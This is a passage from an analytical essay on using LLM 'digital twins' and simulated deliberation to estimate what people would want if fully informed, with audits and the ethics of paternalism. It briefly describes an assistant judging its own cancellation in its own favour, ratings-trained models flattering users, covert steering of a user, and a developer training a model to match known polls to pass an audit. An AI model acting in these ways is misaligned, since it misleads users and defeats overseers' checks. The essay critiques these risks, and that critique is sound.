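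Their results show how misleading a single accuracy figure can be. Accuracy is scored as 1 minus the distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. Suppose half of a group answers 4 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the other half answers 6. A program that answers 5 for everybody is always one point off, so its accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 83%, although it can't tell any two people apart. In the studies, the twins' accuracy was 74.8%, compared with 73.4% for the same language model with no information about the person and 62.9% for random answers. Twins given only demographic facts did about as well as twins given the full 500 answers. Across people, the correlation between twins' and humans' answers averaged only 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

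The two research groups used different information and questions, which may explain part of the gap. Results from 2026 are also mixed. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) raised a small model's exact accuracy from about 57% to 62% by selecting which earlier answers to use for each prediction. But Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, found that twins can reproduce average human effects while revealing little about which individuals differ from the average. They point out that shuffling the simulated answers among participants would leave the averages unchanged. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) likewise concludes that a low average error doesn't show that a model has captured an individual.

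So a simulation could probably report what people like Ana tend to say, but much less reliably how Ana differs from them. Companies that sell simulations have an obvious interest in blurring this distinction. Peng and colleagues note that one start-up based on Park and colleagues' work recently raised $100 million.

### Simulating people who learn something

To estimate informed approval, a simulation must also predict how new information would change someone's mind. We can test these predictions against deliberative polls, which record what people thought before and after learning about and discussing an issue.

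Wali and Tayyab gave five language models the profiles of participants in America in One Room and had them answer questions about the opposing party before and after reading a balanced briefing. The real participants had become slightly less hostile after discussing politics, by 0.21 points. In the simulations, hostility rose by 0.50 with GPT-5.1, fell by between 1.04 and 1.42 with models from Google, Anthropic and Meta, and hardly changed with DeepSeek's. The researchers then replaced the briefing with articles on subjects such as gardening and the history of pasta. Hostility fell by 0.75 with both GPT-5.1 and Google's model, more than three times the fall among the real participants.

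The comparison is a little unfair, because the real participants also met people who disagreed with them. Jang and colleagues included discussion in their test and used newer models. They built 498 simulated citizens from the records of people who had answered the first Shin-Kori survey. Before the simulated citizens received any information, their support for finishing the reactors ranged from 29% to 89% depending on the model, compared with 57% in the real panel. Reading summaries of both sides' arguments lowered support in five of the six models, by up to 28 percentage points, whereas the real panel's support had risen slightly.

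The simulated citizens then debated in groups of six. Hearing from each other made little difference, since versions that saw only their own earlier remarks finished within 9 points of the debaters. But when the researchers presented an opposing argument as something the simulated citizens had said earlier, between 81% and 93% of them switched sides. Richer simulations might do better, because these had only five facts about each person and lacked the real session's expert presentations and moderators. For now, a reasonable-sounding discussion among simulated people is poor evidence of what real people would conclude.

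### Accurate about the wrong answers

Most of these accuracy figures measure how well an estimator predicts answers that people actually gave. Park and colleagues compared their simulations with survey answers, and the Swiss predictor was tested against what people said they would want. Neither test measures how well anyone can predict a fully informed person's answers, because no fully informed person has ever been surveyed. The tests with deliberative polls come closer, because their participants had become better informed, though not fully informed.

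A simulation that accurately predicts a person's actual answers may still get her informed answers wrong. A perfect simulation of Ana would give her life a 9, because she does. To estimate her informed rating, someone has to change the simulation by adding facts and correcting mistakes, and nobody has tested the changed version. Suppose two companies build simulations that correctly predict every answer Ana has ever given. Both companies then add the same facts about her old friends and about how the assistant trained her. One simulation gives her life a 4 and the other gives it an 8. Nobody can tell from her past answers which is right, because both simulations predicted them all.

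We can test predictions about smaller steps. Before anyone tells Ana some fact about an old friend, each company could write down how the news will affect her wish to visit. If a company gets fifty such predictions right, we have some reason to trust its next one. But these tests only cover facts that Ana can take in one at a time, and the difficult part of idealization may be taking them in together, or acquiring feelings she doesn't have now.

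Hospitals have a milder version of this problem. As Earp and colleagues explain, an unconscious patient can't confirm a prediction of what he would want. He may die without ever confirming it, and if he recovers, his illness may have changed what he wants. They recommend comparing predictions with what healthy people say about imagined situations, and with what patients say shortly before they lose the ability to decide and after they regain it. These checks are sensible, but they rely on the person's own answer being correct, and a man who says he would refuse a ventilator may be wrong about what living with one is like.

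### When the best estimator is the one under judgment

Ana's assistant has five years of her messages and a record of her reactions to thousands of suggestions, so it can probably predict her choices better than any researcher could. Suppose it correctly predicts 95% of her choices of films, meals and company, while an outside estimator predicts 75%. The assistant may then seem the obvious choice for estimating what a fully informed Ana would want.

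But the assistant earned its 95% on questions where Ana could catch its mistakes and where it gained nothing by being wrong. Nobody can check whether a fully informed Ana would cancel the assistant, and its makers lose money if she would. The assistant could be right about every film and still answer this question in its own favour without lowering its measured accuracy. This needn't be deliberate deceit, since a system that learned from ratings may describe people as content because they like to hear it.

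If a very capable AI system replaced Ana's beliefs with its own, as in Yudkowsky's procedure, any bias in those beliefs would also bias her verdict, even if the system modeled her values perfectly.

Some developers already ask their systems to make estimates of this kind. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its model to behave, refers to what users would endorse on reflection. Suppose a man asks Claude to write his weekly reports. On reflection, he would probably be happy to leave them to Claude if he only wants them finished, but he might not be if he took the job to learn to write. Claude has to judge which is true, perhaps from a few messages.

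This is probably a better aim than high ratings, because Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to some conversations that had misled them. But it makes Claude the judge of whether people rely on Claude too much, and Anthropic earns money when they use it. The company could check Claude's judgements by showing some users, months later, how they had relied on Claude and asking whether they endorse it. Claude would still have influenced these users, but their answers would be real, and an outside organization could collect them.

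### Outside estimates and audits

Estimators with nothing to gain can still make the same mistakes, so using disinterested people and systems, and giving their estimates more weight when they agree, is an imperfect safeguard. Jang and colleagues tested six models from four companies. After the simulated debates, all six produced majorities against finishing the reactors, while the real panel ended with 59.2% in favour. Yet all six correctly stated the real panel's recommendation when the researchers asked directly.

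Common training methods may be part of the reason. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes research which found that post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, makes models from several families behave less like humans. A second language model may therefore be a worse check on the first than a human with less information.

The best check is to inform some real people as fully as possible. Suppose the assistant's maker has 10,000 customers like Ana, and a simulation predicts that with full information they would rate their lives at 7 on average. An outside group picks 100 of them at random, shows them how the assistant trained them, pays them to go three months without it, and arranges visits to old friends. They then rate their lives at 4 on average, but the simulation predicted 6.5 for these 100 people. Because the simulation was 2.5 points too high,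 the group subtracts 2.5 from 7 and estimates 4.5 for all the customers.

Wang and colleagues use more careful versions of this correction, which statisticians call prediction-powered inference. It can remove an error in the average, but it can't supply information about individuals that the simulation lacked, so Ana would learn how people like her respond but not how she would. The simulation may not improve the estimate of the average much either. Peng and colleagues calculate that, for a typical question in their studies, the average answer of all the twins was about as accurate as the average of ten randomly chosen people. If that held here, the 100 informed customers would give a far more accurate average than the 10,000 simulated ones.

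These customers might still judge by trained tastes, and those who agree to give up the assistant for three months may be the ones who already had doubts. An audit therefore gives better evidence than a simulation, but it still doesn't give the verdict of a fully informed person.

Hewitt and colleagues have used informed people to audit how AI systems influence opinion. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six language models. Most of the participants discussed topics from earlier deliberative polls, and the researchers compared their changes in opinion on 65 proposals with the changes in those polls. Opinions tended to move in the same direction as they had in the polls. This didn't happen among people who talked to the models about travel. The result is some evidence against crude manipulation. But the gap between Democrats and Republicans, which had shrunk by 0.31 points in the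 deliberative polls, did not shrink after the conversations with AI.

A model could also match the average change while misleading particular people, or its developer could train it to match the known polls. Hewitt and colleagues say they don't intend their benchmark as a training target. An auditor would do better to keep some polls secret and run new ones regularly, although this is expensive.

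### Overruling people in the name of their ideal selves

Suppose the estimate is right, and Ana still refuses to give up her assistant. Cancelling it anyway, for her own good, would be paternalistic. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe (2023) says paternalism limits a person's freedom or interferes with her decisions, against her will or her values, for her own good. He counts manipulation as interference, so an AI system that quietly steered Ana back to her friends would be paternalistic too.

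One reply is that this kind of paternalism doesn't impose anyone else's values on her. Ben-Moshe contrasts two cases. In the first, a Jehovah's Witness refuses blood, and a doctor gives it anyway because their society considers such religious beliefs mistaken. In the second, Mr. R. is paralysed in a riding accident and, a few days later, asks his doctors to disconnect his ventilator. Two years earlier, he had imagined exactly such an accident and told his wife that he would never prefer death. An intern who wants to refuse his request can say that she is defending Mr. R.'s own values. Ben-Moshe calls this *internal* paternalism and thinks it is easier to justify.

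He raises the natural objection that someone who resents unwanted treatment may not resent it any less because an ideal version of himself would have wanted it. He answers that it matters whether the patient could come to accept the ideal self's authority by deliberating from his current views, and not through a blow to the head or a sudden conversion. This also limits alienation, since a verdict Mr. R. could reach by his own reasoning isn't wholly foreign to him.

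The answer is reasonable in principle, but in practice the intern has to judge what Mr. R.'s ideal self would want and also whether Mr. R. could be brought to agree. Ben-Moshe allows that Mr. R. may now be too distressed to deliberate. If she has an 80% chance of being right about each, and the two are independent, she has only a 64% chance of being right about both. She also has little evidence, because Mr. R. made his promise before he was paralysed and has been paralysed for only a few days. Asking him to wait and talk to people who have lived with such injuries seems much easier to defend than refusing him permanently.

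How accurate a prediction needs to be depends on its use. When a patient is unconscious, somebody has to choose for him, and a predictor that is right 70% of the time may be the best guide available. Mr. R. and Ana can answer for themselves, so a prediction should have to be far more accurate before anyone uses it to overrule them. Nobody can show that predictions of informed approval are that accurate.

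Modelled democracy raises this objection for a whole country. A voter whose side won the count but lost after the correction has to trust a statistician's view of what she would have thought if she had known more, whereas the losers of an ordinary election can count the votes. Ahlstrom-Vij could correctly reply that ordinary elections also force people to live with decisions they oppose, but they don't require the losers to accept that they would have voted for the other side if they had known more.

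### A right to refuse

Most of these worries shrink if the estimate is only advice. Someone could tell Ana what her informed self would probably want, give the reasons and let her decide. Earp and colleagues mention a similar use of their predictor, in which a healthy person has it fill in her instructions for future treatment and then corrects them. Her corrections protect her from the predictor's mistakes and show its makers where it goes wrong.

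Being able to refuse the estimate protects Ana much better from the official who claims to know what she would want than from her assistant. If the assistant has trained her to dismiss any criticism of it, she will dismiss the estimate too. The estimate is still too uncertain to justify overriding her, but the company shouldn't be able to cite her refusal as proof that the estimate was wrong.

People may also want to refuse to be simulated at all. In an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Park says that a simulation of a person, like her genetic data, should belong to her and be under her control. The risk of manipulation is a strong reason for this, in addition to privacy. A simulation that could predict which facts would change Ana's mind could also predict which sales pitch would, and a company could try thousands of pitches on it before speaking to her. Better methods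 of estimating informed approval would therefore also make it easier to manipulate people's actual approval, which those estimates are supposed to correct.

A right to refuse works best for decisions that mainly affect one person. Ana can keep her assistant while her neighbour gives his up, but they both have to live in the same future. If an AI system or a government estimated what everyone would want with full information, the public could vote on whether to accept the result. Voters would judge the estimate by their present opinions, including any that AI systems had already shaped.
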